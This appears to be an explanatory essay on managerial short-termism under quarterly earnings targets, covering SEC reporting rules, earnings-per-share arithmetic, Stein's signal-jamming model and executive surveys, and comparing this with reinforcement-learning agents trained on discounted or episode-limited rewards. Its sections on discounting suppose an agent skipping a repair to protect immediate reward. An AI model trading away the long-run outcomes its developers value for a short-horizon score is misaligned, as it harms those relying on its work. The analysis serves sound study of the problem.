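# Managerial Short-Termism under Quarterly Earnings Pressure, and What It Predicts about AI Agents Rewarded on Short-Horizon Metrics

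## Quarterly earnings targets and discounted rewards: the background

Managerial short-termism, which economists also call myopia, means giving up more valuable later results for less valuable results now. The standard example is a chief executive who cancels a promising research project late in a quarter because the company would otherwise report slightly less profit than investors expect. *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a rule proposed by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists putting off maintenance, trimming advertising and delaying new hires as other common forms. Economists have debated since the 1980s how much harm such choices do and whether some of the pressure behind them is useful. AI developers face a similar-looking problem when they train a system on rewards that arrive soon after each action, because the system may learn to neglect later results.

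### Quarterly reports and the consensus forecast

A company whose shares trade on a US exchange normally files three quarterly reports a year on Form 10-Q and covers the fourth quarter in its annual report, Form 10-K. Each quarterly report is due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, depending on the company's regulatory category. An outside accountant reviews the quarterly figures, a lighter check than the audit of the annual ones. *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, from the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, explains that the chief executive and the chief financial officer must both certify that the report is accurate. The SEC has required quarterly reports since 1970, but in May 2026 it proposed letting companies file half-yearly ones instead.

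Investors usually know the headline numbers before a 10-Q appears, because most companies publish an earnings release first. Many also hold a conference call at which analysts question executives. For fiscal years reported in 2024, the SEC found that larger companies issued a release with about 92 percent of their quarterly and annual filings, and smaller companies with 56 percent. Share prices move on the release, and research that the SEC cites found no significant further reaction, on average, when the 10-Q followed. The SEC requires the 10-Q, but no SEC rule fixes how often a company must publish releases or hold calls. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins (2026), wrote in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* that the company alone decides how often to do either.

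Earnings per share, the number that gets most of the attention, is the profit that belongs to ordinary shareholders divided by the number of ordinary shares outstanding. A company that earns $50 million in a quarter and has 100 million shares reports 50 cents. Deloitte's *A Roadmap to the Presentation and Disclosure of Earnings per Share* sets out several versions of the figure. The basic version is the plain division. The diluted version also allows for shares that the company may yet have to issue, for instance to employees who hold stock options. Many companies add their own version, which leaves out certain charges or gains and so departs from generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the US accounting rulebook. The economist Stephen Terry (2023) notes in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* that investors tend to follow adjusted profits of this kind, known as "Street" earnings,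 more closely than the GAAP figures, and that companies have more discretion over them.

Analysts, most of whom work for banks and brokerage firms, publish forecasts of earnings per share for the companies they cover. Data providers collect these forecasts, and their median or average is the consensus forecast. For most large companies, this is the earnings target, the profit outsiders expect for the period. Executives can influence it by publishing their own forecasts, but neither the board of directors nor a regulator sets it. When a company reports its earnings, newspapers describe the result as a "beat" or a "miss". Across thousands of companies, reported profits cluster at or just above the forecast.

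When a company misses its earnings target by a cent, its share price can fall by much more than the shortfall in profit. If investors expect 50 cents a share and the company reports 49, profit is 2 percent lower than expected, and a proportional fall in the share price would also be 2 percent. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel, reports that eBay's share price dropped 22 percent when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below the consensus forecast. This is only one case, and an earnings release carries other news too, often including the company's own outlook. But the missing cent alone cannot explain a fall that large, so investors must have concluded something about the company's future.

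Executives also have personal reasons to worry about missing forecasts. Terry compared US companies whose annual profits landed just above the consensus forecast with companies that fell just short of it. Chief executives and chief financial officers at the companies just above it received about 3.6 percent more total pay. They were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year, against an average departure rate of 12.3 percent, and their companies' shares did better in the ten days around the announcement. Terry states that these gaps are not the effect of meeting the forecast. A company that cannot raise its earnings by one more cent may have deeper problems, and its board may be reacting to those. Terry still concludes that managers' fear of missing forecasts looks justified.

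### What a spending cut does to this quarter's profit

An executive whose company is a cent short of its earnings target can close the gap in two broad ways. Accrual management raises reported profit through accounting choices, such as a more optimistic estimate of how many customers will pay their bills, without changing the business itself. Real earnings management changes what the company does, such as by cutting research or delaying a repair. How much a real cut helps depends heavily on how accounting rules treat the spending.

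When a company buys a machine or builds a plant, it records an asset and subtracts the cost from profit gradually, as depreciation, over the years it expects to use the asset. But under a GAAP standard that dates from 1974, a company subtracts research and development spending from profit as soon as it incurs the cost, even if the work will not yield a product for a decade. One reason is that research may never yield anything, so accountants are reluctant to record it as an asset. Spending on advertising and routine repairs generally reduces profit immediately too.

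In the earlier example of a company with 100 million shares, suppose the consensus forecast is 50 cents per share and, three weeks before the quarter ends, the finance department projects 49. The one-cent shortfall equals $1 million of after-tax profit. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, each dollar the company does not spend adds 79 cents to after-tax profit, so it could close the gap by cutting research spending by $1 million ÷ 0.79, or about $1.27 million.

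Suppose the company instead cuts the $1.27 million from an order for equipment that it would have depreciated in equal amounts over ten years, or forty quarters. The cut would reduce this quarter's expenses by only one fortieth of that amount.

| | Cut $1.27 million of research | Cut $1.27 million of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost removed from this quarter's accounts | $1.27 million | about $32,000 |
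| Added profit after 21% tax | $1 million | about $25,000 |
| Added earnings per share | 1 cent | 0.025 cents |
| Reported earnings per share | 50 cents | 49.025 cents |

Either way the company keeps $1.27 million in cash before tax, but the effect on reported profit differs by a factor of forty. To gain the whole cent by cutting equipment spending, the company would have to cancel about $51 million of orders.

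The $1.27 million cut is a little over 4 percent of what such a company spends on research. Research and development equals around 60 percent of profits at a typical firm in Terry's data, so a company with that ratio and $49 million of quarterly profit spends about $29 million a quarter on research. Half the cut could be enough to meet the target, because companies round earnings per share to the nearest cent, and 49.5 cents becomes 50.

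Whether the cut is short-termist depends on what the project would have returned. If spending the $1.27 million would have returned $1 million in today's money, cancelling the project was the right decision, whatever the motive. If it would have returned $2 million, the owners have given up $730,000 of value, before tax, to gain a cent in one quarter's report. An outsider sees the same lower research figure in both cases, which is much of why economists find short-termism hard to measure. A further complication is that the company may only postpone the work to the next quarter. It then loses only some time, but the $1.27 million becomes a cost in that quarter, when the company may again need to find a cent.

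### Discounted rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives information about its situation and takes an action. The situation then changes, and a scoring rule produces a number called the reward. As these steps repeat, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that the kinds of action that led to more reward become more likely. Developers have used the method for programs that play board games, for robots, and for language models that write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. They have to specify what earns reward and when, but not the right action in each situation.

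An action can affect rewards long after the agent takes it, so the training algorithm needs some way to weigh a reward now against a reward later. The usual quantity is the discounted return. Write r₀ for the reward that arrives immediately, r₁ for the reward one step later, and so on, and choose a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The return is then

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each reward counts for its size times the discount factor raised to the power of its delay in steps. At a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later, 0.81 after two steps and about 0.35 after ten. At a factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts in the agent's training. As the factor approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full.

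One reason to discount future rewards is that their sum can otherwise grow without limit in a task with no natural end. Two courses of action may then both add up to infinity, leaving no basis for choosing between them. Distant rewards also depend on many later events, so they are weak evidence of whether a particular action was good, and giving them less weight often makes learning steadier. Discounting can also be interpreted as risk, because a factor of 0.95 per step weights rewards exactly as if the process had a 5 percent chance of stopping at each step.

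By a common rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … A factor of 0.90 gives a horizon of 10 steps, 0.95 gives 20, and 0.99 gives 100. A reward exactly that far off still has a weight of slightly more than a third, and the weights keep shrinking smoothly beyond it. The length of the horizon in hours or days depends on how long a step lasts. With a factor of 0.99, the horizon is under two minutes if each step takes a second and more than three months if each step takes a day.

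The choice of discount factor can determine whether an agent repairs a machine it runs. Suppose the repair reduces the agent's reward by 1 unit now, prevents a loss of 2 units ten steps later, and has no other effect.

At a discount factor of 0.90, the saving is worth 2 × 0.90¹⁰, or about 0.70. That is less than the cost of 1, so the course of action with the highest return skips the repair. Raising only the discount factor, to 0.95, makes the saving worth 2 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 1.20, so the best course is to make the repair. The decision flips at a factor of about 0.933, where the horizon is roughly 15 steps. A horizon equal to the delay is therefore not enough here. At 0.90 both are ten steps, but the repair would have to save almost 2.9 units, rather than 2, to be worth its cost.

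Whether skipping the repair counts as short-termism depends on what the developers wanted. Companies also discount future money, and this isn't usually considered myopic. At 10 percent a year, a dollar that arrives next year is worth about 91 cents today. If the developers themselves discount later savings by a factor of 0.90 per step, the agent that skips the repair is doing what they want. If they value those savings in full, and chose 0.90 because it made training easier, the agent gives up 2 to keep 1, which fits the definition of short-termism.

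Later rewards can also be cut off abruptly. Developers often divide training into episodes, each a complete run of a task, and nothing that happens after an episode ends affects its reward. If the episode ends at step eight, a saving at step ten adds nothing to the reward, even with a discount factor of 1. This cutoff matters for language-model agents because their developers often use little or no discounting within an episode, so the episode's end is the main limit on which consequences count in training.

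These calculations identify the course of action that earns the highest return under a given reward, but they do not establish what a trained agent will do. Training is imperfect, and an agent may carry habits into settings where the developers' reward no longer applies. Similarly, the accounting shows that cutting research would close the gap for an executive who is a cent short of the target, but evidence is needed to establish whether executives do this.

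Economists have collected much of that evidence from surveys, company accounts, injury records and changes in the law. The question is what it predicts about AI agents that developers train or score on short-horizon measures. The two worked examples don't settle this, although each involves an immediate loss and a benefit that counts too late. An executive understands what the cancelled project was worth, may own shares in the company and worries about the next job, while an agent has whatever tendencies its training produced. The executive also has a threshold to meet, the consensus forecast, whereas a discount factor sets no threshold. Any claim that the two cases are alike therefore needs evidence, some of it from tests on AI systems themselves.

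## Models of why rational managers sacrifice the long run

An executive who is a cent per share short of the earnings target can make up the difference by cutting research, but investors know this. If they recognize that the extra earnings came from the cut, the share price shouldn't rise, and a rational executive has no reason to make the cut. Many academic economists in the 1980s dismissed worries about short-termism on these grounds.

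Froot, Perold and Stein, in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, illustrate the argument with a manufacturer that spends $100 million on modernizing a plant. The savings begin two years later and are worth $300 million in today's money. If investors understand the project, the company's market value rises by $200 million on the announcement. Even a shareholder who plans to sell next week gains, and a manager who wants a high share price should go ahead.

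The same economists then imagine a company that raises its research budget by $100 million, again to earn an eventual $300 million, but whose shareholders know less than its managers. The shareholders see profit fall by $100 million and cannot tell whether the company is investing or its existing business is deteriorating, so they may reasonably mark the shares down. The managers have to choose between the company's long-run value and its current share price.

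Most models of short-termism assume that managers know something outsiders do not. The managers are rational, and usually the investors are too. The models differ in what outsiders do not observe, and therefore in which spending managers will cut and whether they might sometimes spend too much.

### Stein's model of hidden borrowing

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers who care about the share price can behave myopically even when investors make the best possible use of what they know. Bebchuk and Levit (2019), in *Should Short-Term Shareholders Have Less Rights?*, treat Stein's model as the canonical one.

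The model begins with what a company would earn in a year if its manager manipulated nothing. Stein calls this natural earnings, and it has two parts:

natural earnings = lasting part + passing part

A new long-term customer adds to the lasting part of earnings, which carries over from year to year and drifts up or down at random, while a one-off order adds to the passing part, which is gone the next year. Nobody, including the manager, observes the two parts separately.

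The manager can add an amount b to this year's earnings by secretly borrowing from next year's. No bank is involved. The manager skips a worthwhile investment, or sells an asset too early, and next year's earnings are lower by an amount c(b). The company therefore reports

reported earnings = natural earnings + b − c(last year's b)

The slope of the cost curve, c′(b), is what the last dollar of borrowing costs next year. Stein assumes that c′(0) = 1 + r, where r is the yearly return that shareholders require. If r is 10 percent, the first dollar costs $1.10 next year, which is a fair price because the investment the manager gives up would have earned only 10 percent. To borrow more, the manager must give up better investments, so the slope rises, and shareholders would be best off with no borrowing.

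Investors see reported earnings but not b. They assume the manager borrows a certain amount every year and correct for it to estimate natural earnings. They then forecast later earnings from a weighted average of these estimates, with weight α, between 0 and 1, on the current year. This weight is close to 0 if most of the variation in earnings is temporary noise, because one year then reveals little, and close to 1 if most changes last. By Stein's formula, α is 0.30 when yearly changes in the lasting part of earnings have about an eighth of the variance of the temporary part.

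The company pays out all its earnings each year as a dividend. The manager owns shares, collects the dividend, sells a fraction π (pi) of the shares at the current price P, and holds the rest. For each unit of stock the manager starts with, the payoff is

U = e + πP + (1 − π) × e′/(1 + r)

where e is this year's reported earnings and e′ is next year's. Earnings after that drop out, because this year's borrowing has no effect on them.

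One more dollar of borrowing changes the payoff in three ways:

1. This year's dividend rises by $1.
2. The share price rises. Investors don't know about the extra dollar, so they take it for natural earnings and raise their forecast for every later year by α. A gain of α a year forever is worth α/r today. The manager sells a fraction π of the stock at the higher price and so gains πα/r.
3. Next year's earnings fall by c′(b). The manager bears this only on the shares still held, so the cost in today's money is (1 − π)c′(b)/(1 + r).

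The manager keeps borrowing until the gain from the last dollar equals its cost:

1 + πα/r = (1 − π)c′(b)/(1 + r)

Rearranging gives Stein's result:

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r]

When π is zero, the right-hand side is 1 + r, and the manager borrows nothing. When π is positive, c′(b) exceeds 1 + r. Stein interprets c′(b) − 1 as the manager's hurdle rate, the lowest expected return at which the manager will approve an investment.

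### The hurdle rate in numbers

Stein's paper contains no numerical example, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose shareholders require a 10 percent return (r = 0.10), the manager sells 5 percent of the stock now (π = 0.05), and investors give this year's earnings a weight of 0.30. The first bracket is 1.10/0.95, or about 1.158. The second is 1 + 0.05 × 0.30/0.10, or 1.15. Their product is about 1.33, so the manager turns down hidden investments that return less than 33 percent, although shareholders require only 10 percent.

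Part of this increase doesn't depend on forecasts. Even with α at zero, the hurdle rate would be about 16 percent, because the manager sells some shares before the cost comes due, to buyers who don't know about it. The rest of the increase comes from investors extrapolating earnings. Each extra dollar of earnings adds 0.30/0.10, or $3, to the company's market value, so even a manager who sells only a twentieth of the stock can gain a good deal.

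| Fraction of stock sold now (π) | Hurdle rate if α = 0.05 | Hurdle rate if α = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 13% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 33% |
| 0.10 | 28% | 59% |

How much the manager borrows depends on how quickly the cost rises. Suppose that borrowing b costs the company c(b) = 1.1b + 0.025b² next year, in millions of dollars. The slope, 1.1 + 0.05b, reaches 1.33 when b is about 4.63, so the manager borrows about $4.63 million and the company gives up $5.63 million next year. That is about $0.54 million more than fair repayment at 10 percent, which would have been $5.09 million.

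### Why managers cut when nobody is fooled

Suppose the company's natural earnings are steady at $100 million. Every year the manager borrows $4.63 million and gives up $5.63 million because of last year's borrowing, so the company reports about $99 million. Investors expect this, so they add the $1 million back, conclude that natural earnings are $100 million, and price the shares correctly. The borrowing lowers reported profit in every year after the first. After the dividend, the company is worth about $990 million, compared with $1 billion if nobody had ever borrowed.

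A manager who skipped the borrowing for one year would still be worse off. The company would bear the $5.63 million cost of last year's borrowing and report $94.37 million. Investors, unable to see that the manager had stopped borrowing, would add their usual $1 million correction and estimate natural earnings at $95.37 million. They would lower their forecasts by 0.30 × $4.63 million, or $1.39 million a year, and the company's market value would fall by about $13.9 million.

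A manager who owned 1 percent of the company would receive $46,300 less in dividends this year and $6,900 less for the shares sold. Next year's higher earnings on the shares still held would be worth $48,600 today. The manager would therefore lose about $4,600 by doing what is best for the company, even though the company would gain nearly half a million dollars.

Promising to stop doesn't help, because investors cannot check the promise. If they believed it, the first dollar of borrowing would bring the manager $1.15 and cost 95 cents, so the manager would break the promise. In this model the manager's best choice is the same whatever amount investors allow for, because their correction is a fixed sum the manager cannot affect. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The manager's behavior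 is called signal jamming, which means distorting a signal that others use to judge you, even though they expect the distortion and correct for it.

Besides literal sales of stock, Stein interprets the fraction π as the chance of a hostile takeover, which would force the manager to sell at the market price, or as the need to raise money by issuing new shares. Pay that depends on the current share price has the same effect. Shareholders who plan to sell soon can also put pressure on managers, but Froot and colleagues warn against measuring this by average turnover. If a tenth of a company's stock changes hands five times a year and the rest never trades, average turnover is 50 percent a year, even though most of the owners are patient.

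Aghion and Stein (2008), in *Growth versus Margins*, explain why a board might not adopt an obvious remedy for short-termism, forbidding managers to sell their stock for years. Managers sometimes need cash early, and those who then hold only stock they cannot sell gain nothing from looking after the company's assets. A board may therefore accept some short-termism because it could not otherwise motivate managers.

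Stein's model has no earnings target. Every extra dollar of earnings raises the share price by the same amount, so the model predicts a steady level of underinvestment, with no extra cuts at companies that are a cent short of the forecast. To explain why earnings cluster at the consensus forecast, a model also needs a reward that jumps at the target, for example because the share price falls sharply after a narrow miss.

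### Which spending suffers

Stein predicts that the least visible investments suffer most, because the manager can borrow from future earnings only in ways that outsiders cannot see. One of his examples is a company that temporarily assigns extra staff to serve its clients and win their loyalty. Investors cannot easily separate this cost from ordinary operating expenses. Another is a company that keeps prices low at first to gain customers who will find it inconvenient to switch later. In that case, short-termism means charging too much, and the accounts do not record this as a separate item.

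Stein expects managers to sacrifice plant and equipment least, because a new factory is hard to hide. The accounting example in the previous section also suggests this, because cutting equipment spending barely helps this quarter's profit.

Research spending is harder to classify. Companies report it separately, which Stein notes helps investors tell it apart from other costs. But Froot and colleagues include it among the "invisible" investments, along with maintenance and advertising, because managers can judge better than outsiders whether the money is well spent. Stein adds that in a large company that does little research, investors may look only at total earnings and treat research like any other expense.

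Stein also expects less short-termism at start-ups. When a company's future depends on a product it has not yet developed, current earnings predict later earnings poorly, so investors give them little weight. In the illustrative figures, reducing α from 0.30 to 0.05 lowers the hurdle rate from 33 to 19 percent.

Merging a research company with a mature one can therefore do harm. Investors judge the combined company largely by its current earnings, so managers may cut research to raise them. Stein offers a suggestive case from the semiconductor maker Analog Devices, which set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance young technology firms. Analog recorded the stakes at cost, so the young firms' losses did not reduce its own profit. In 1985 a change in accounting standards forced Analog to include their expenses, which averaged 18 percent of its profits over the next three years. The subsidiary's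 new investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's own research spending kept growing. The drop is what one would expect if the accounting mattered, but this is a single company, and its managers may have run short of good ventures.

The prediction about visibility also makes the theory hard to test. If the worst cuts fall on spending that accounts don't record, researchers who study accounts will miss them. They may find that managers aren't cutting plant and equipment, but the model predicts that anyway.

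### Jensen's case for stock-market pressure

Stein wrote partly in answer to the financial economist Michael Jensen, who had argued in a 1986 article on takeovers that managers become short-sighted when they care too little about the share price, for example because they own little stock or receive bonuses that depend on accounting profit. On this view, stock-market pressure is a cure because it restrains managers who would otherwise spend shareholders' money on projects that suit themselves, and managers who complain about the pressure are defending their freedom to spend. Such spending is the standard example of an agency conflict, in which someone acting for others wants something different from what they want.

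Jensen pointed to a 1985 study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella, who found that share prices usually rise when companies announce more capital spending. He reasoned that if investors reward investment, managers who want a high share price will not hold it back. Stein accepts the finding but rejects this inference. If investors require a 10 percent return, a $100 million project that returns 10 percent after one year is worth exactly what it costs, and announcing it adds nothing to the company's value. A project that returns 33 percent pays $133 million, worth about $121 million today, so announcing it adds about $21 million. When managers approve only high-return projects, each announcement adds more value, so share prices can rise on announcements even if managers invest too little. The study also covers only announced spending, so it is weak evidence either way about investment that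 investors can't see.

Jensen also cited young companies such as Genentech, which had high share prices while they invested heavily and lost money. Stein again answers that investors give a start-up's current earnings little weight, and that we can infer little about mature companies from this.

Evidence from leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money, does not settle the dispute. Steven Kaplan found that companies reduced both costs and investment after such deals. Jensen's followers can say that the new owners stopped wasteful projects. Stein replies that they probably stopped some good projects too, including some that the accounts record as operating costs, so part of the apparent gain in efficiency may be lost investment. He objects that the opposing view assumes outsiders can remove bad spending and leave good spending alone, although they know less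 than the managers they are disciplining. He does not claim that pressure is always harmful.

Later economists have built Jensen's idea into their models. In Thakor (2020), *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value*, managers prefer long projects because these let them extract more from the company for themselves. Short projects reduce this agency conflict and, for some companies, maximize value. In Terry's model, earnings targets likewise restrain managers who would otherwise overspend on research. Whether short-term pressure is harmful therefore depends on what managers would do without it, which cannot be determined from models of either hidden borrowing or empire-building.

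### Reputation, visible spending and measured tasks

A manager who owns no stock can still be short-sighted. In *Managerial Incentives for Short-Term Results*, Narayanan (1985) considers a manager whose wage depends on reputation and who has private information about his or her decisions. By choosing projects that pay off quickly, the manager looks capable and earns a higher wage sooner, even if slower projects would have been better for shareholders. Narayanan finds that the temptation is weaker for experienced managers, for those with long contracts and at riskier companies. Experience and risk may matter because early profits do little to change opinions of a manager who has a long record or whose company has volatile earnings anyway.

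Narayanan's model and Stein's can make different predictions about a chief executive in the final year before retirement. Narayanan's model predicts little short-termism, because the executive has little reputation left to build. Stein's predicts a lot if the executive is about to sell a large holding of stock, because π is then high. Narayanan (1996), in *Form of Compensation and Managerial Decision Horizon*, finds that contracts paid entirely in cash lead managers to underinvest in the long term, while contracts paid entirely in stock lead them to overinvest. Combining cash with restricted stock, which the manager cannot sell at once, can produce efficient investment.

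Managers who care about the current share price may also overinvest, depending on what investors can observe. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?*, model a manager much like Stein's. Managers invest too little when investors cannot observe how much the company invests, as in Stein's model, and too much when investors can observe the amount but not how productive it will be. A manager with excellent projects would want to invest heavily, so investors treat a large budget as a good sign, and managers with ordinary projects have a reason to enlarge theirs.

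In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The model doesn't require investors or a share price. The burden on the worker depends on total effort, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the rest. Their examples include production workers on piece rates who neglect their machines, and teachers who drop creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that are tested.

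A made-up example shows how a bonus can backfire. A worker on a flat wage works 40 hours a week and divides them as the employer asks. An hour of production is worth $50. Each of the first ten hours of maintenance prevents $150 of later breakdowns, and further maintenance is worth nothing. With 30 hours of production and ten of maintenance, the week is worth $3,000. The employer then adds a bonus for output. The worker now works 45 hours, all on production, and the week is worth $2,250 before subtracting the bonus. The worker is working harder and measured output has risen by half, but the company has lost a quarter of the value.

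Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on other tasks that compete for the same person's attention. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even when good measures of output exist. A fixed wage works only if the worker will do a reasonable job without a bonus. Employers can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, or let workers own the machine they use, so that they bear the cost of its wear. But a worker who owns the machine and has weak incentives to produce may use it too cautiously instead of too hard.

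This model produces short-termism when later results are also harder to measure, as with maintenance, though nothing in it is specifically about time. It doesn't require deception either, since the employer may know that the machines are going without oil and still be unable to write a contract that rewards oiling them.

Aghion and Stein combine the division of effort with the manager's concern about the share price from Stein's model. In their model, a manager can work on sales growth or profit margins, and investors watch both. Investors learn most about a manager's ability from whichever measure the manager is working on, so if they believe the company is pursuing growth, they give growth figures more weight. This gives the manager a reason to keep pursuing growth. With one set of parameters, growth is the better strategy as long as an index of the market's size is above 1, but a manager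 can remain stuck with it until the index falls to 0.71. Between those two points the company invests too much in growth, the opposite of what a manager trying to raise current earnings would do.

### When share prices are wrong

In Stein's model, investors price the company correctly given the information they have. *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Hellwig, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, studies what happens when investors misprice the company, using a model without managers. One group of shareholders decides how much to invest. After news about the company's prospects arrives, they sell to a second group, which hires workers and collects the profit. If the first group cannot get a positive price, they close the company and receive nothing.

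If the share price always equals expected profit, the first group invests the right amount and never closes a company worth keeping. Hellwig proves that this result fails under almost any departure from correct pricing. The two groups then want different plans, and, except by coincidence, some other plan would leave both better off. They cannot carry out that plan, which economists call time-inconsistent, because the second group would abandon its part after buying the company.

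In the detailed version of the model, shares can be mispriced even when no one makes a mistake. Traders with private information can each buy only a limited amount and cannot bet against the company, while other traders buy for unrelated reasons. The price therefore equals what the shares are worth to the informed trader who is undecided about buying. That trader is an optimist after good news and a pessimist after bad news, so the price overreacts to both.

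Suppose the new owners would expect revenue of $100 million and spend $70 million on wages, for a profit of $30 million. After bad news, the trader who sets the price expects revenue of only $65 million. Wages would exceed that by $5 million, so the shares cannot sell for a positive price, and the first group closes a company that was worth $30 million. A promise to hire fewer workers could keep the price above zero, but the new owners would profit by breaking it once they had control. After good news, the trader might expect revenue of $130 million and value the company at $60 million, twice its worth. Because the first group benefits when the price is too high and can lose no more than its investment when the price is too low, it often invests too much at the start.

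Individual companies in this model may thus overinvest and then abandon good projects. Hellwig finds that when this happens, total investment across the economy ends up too low, because the lost projects reduce overall profits and share prices. Giving the first group lasting control of the company makes planning consistent again but can also make matters worse, because those shareholders would have the company hire too many workers after good news to push up the share price.

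Hellwig's result that correct prices are enough for good planning seems to contradict Stein because the two models give buyers different information. Hellwig's buyers know how much the earlier shareholders invested, whereas Stein's investors don't know what the manager has cut. Accurate use of public information therefore protects long-term investment only if the investment is itself public. Hellwig mistakenly lists Stein's paper among explanations that rely on psychological biases, though everyone in Stein's model is rational. Hellwig's own model isn't designed to match particular facts, so it shows how short-termism could arise among shareholders but doesn't measure how much of it does.

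### Where the predictions differ

| Model | Main distortion | Where it should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Stein | Too little hidden investment | Managers depend on the current share price, and current earnings predict later ones well |
| Narayanan (1985) | Too many quick projects | Inexperienced managers, short contracts, less risky companies |
| Bebchuk and Stole | Too much investment when its amount is visible but its quality is not | Managers care about the current share price |
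| Holmstrom and Milgrom | Too little effort on unmeasured tasks | Strong rewards for a measured task that competes for the same attention |
| Aghion and Stein | Too much effort on the measure investors favor | Managers care strongly about the current share price |
| Hellwig | Too much investment at first, then closure of good projects | Hiring responds strongly to expected revenue |

Research spending is a useful test because companies publish the amount, but outsiders struggle to judge the quality of the research. Bebchuk and Stole predict overinvestment under these conditions. If companies under pressure cut research instead, investors are probably reacting more to reported profit than to reported research spending, or managers have some other reason to worry about a target.

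The models also differ on whether listed companies invest too little or too much. Companies with scattered shareholders should overinvest if their managers mainly want to build empires, but underinvest if their managers mainly worry about the share price, especially where that price depends heavily on current profit. *Does the Stock Market Harm Investment Incentives?* compares listed US companies with similar unlisted ones. The listed companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities, most of all in industries where share prices are most sensitive to current profits. That pattern fits Stein's α better than it fits empire-building. But companies choose whether to list, so the listed ones may differ from their unlisted matches in ways the data don't record.

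## What executives say, and what they do in laboratory experiments

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a cut in research spending is sensible or short-termist, but the managers who made it usually can, so some researchers have asked them. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), the best-known of these studies, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them in November 2003, and interviewed another 20.

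The researchers emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of an association of financial executives, approached others through two university forums, and received 267 replies, a response rate of 8.4 percent. Another 134 people filled in paper copies left on the chairs at a conference in New York, bringing the combined response rate to 10.4 percent. Most respondents were chief financial officers and the rest held jobs such as treasurer or controller, so "finance chiefs" is a fair shorthand. The main results cover the 312 companies identified as publicly traded, about 300 of which answered each question. These companies were larger and more profitable than the typical listed company.

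Nine in ten people did not reply, so executives with a grievance about earnings pressure may be overrepresented. The researchers found no important differences between early and late replies, or between people who named their company and those who stayed anonymous. This is some reassurance, but the people who never replied might still have answered differently.

### What finance chiefs said they would cut

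The finance chiefs were asked what steps their company might take, within the accounting rules, if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. Of those who answered, 79.9 percent agreed that it might reduce discretionary spending, and 55.3 percent agreed that it might delay a new project even if this meant a small sacrifice in value.

The higher figure is the weaker evidence of short-termism. The question about cutting spending gave research, advertising and maintenance as examples of a single category, so a finance chief who would cut advertising but never research would have agreed. It also didn't mention any loss of value, and some of the spending may have been wasteful. The question about delaying a project did specify a sacrifice, so more than half of the finance chiefs accepted that their company might knowingly give up some value.

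Another question described a company whose cost of capital, the return its investors require, is 12 percent. Late in the quarter, it finds a project that returns 16 percent and is no riskier than the rest of the business. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share, and taking the project would reduce this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. For each of four levels of earnings without the project, the finance chiefs gave the probability, in steps of 20 percentage points, that their company would take it.

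| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average probability of taking it | Respondents who put the probability at 40% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 13% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 34% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 39% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 45% |

The project and its cost are the same in every row, so only the company's position relative to the forecast can explain the differences. The largest drop, 21 percentage points, comes where the project would make the company miss a forecast it would otherwise meet.

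But the last two rows are puzzling because they fit neither of two explanations. If finance chiefs cared only about whether they met the forecast, a company already 50 cents short would lose nothing by taking the project, and the probability should return to about 80 percent. If every cent mattered equally, as in Stein's model, the probability should be the same in all four rows. Graham and colleagues had expected more executives to accept the project in the last row. Perhaps a larger miss is worse than a small one, or perhaps the respondents pictured a company in trouble that needed to save money.

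The question didn't specify the project's size or duration, both of which affect how much value is lost by rejecting it. Suppose the company has 100 million shares and the ten cents represents $10 million of after-tax spending on the project. If the project pays off in a single sum, it is worth about $360,000 more than it costs if the payoff comes after one year, and about $1.9 million more if it comes after five. The company would earn about $190 million in the quarter, so rejecting the project would cost its owners 1 percent of one quarter's profit or less. The answers therefore suggest that many executives would give up small amounts of value to avoid a miss, but they are little evidence of whether executives would give up large amounts.

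Some companies may also have refused because they require a return of more than 16 percent from any project. James Poterba and Lawrence Summers surveyed chief executives of large US companies for *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (1995) and found an average hurdle rate of 12.2 percent after inflation, well above the average return that shareholders had earned over the previous half-century. With inflation of 2 percent, that equals a nominal rate of about 14.4 percent. A company with the average hurdle rate would therefore still accept a 16 percent project, but one with a slightly higher rate would not.

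Stein's model predicts high hurdle rates, but they have other possible causes. A head office may set a high rate because it expects its divisions to submit optimistic forecasts, or because its managers have time to supervise only a few projects. A high hurdle rate also cannot explain why finance chiefs became less willing to take the same project when it would make them miss the earnings forecast.

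### The misquoted 78 percent

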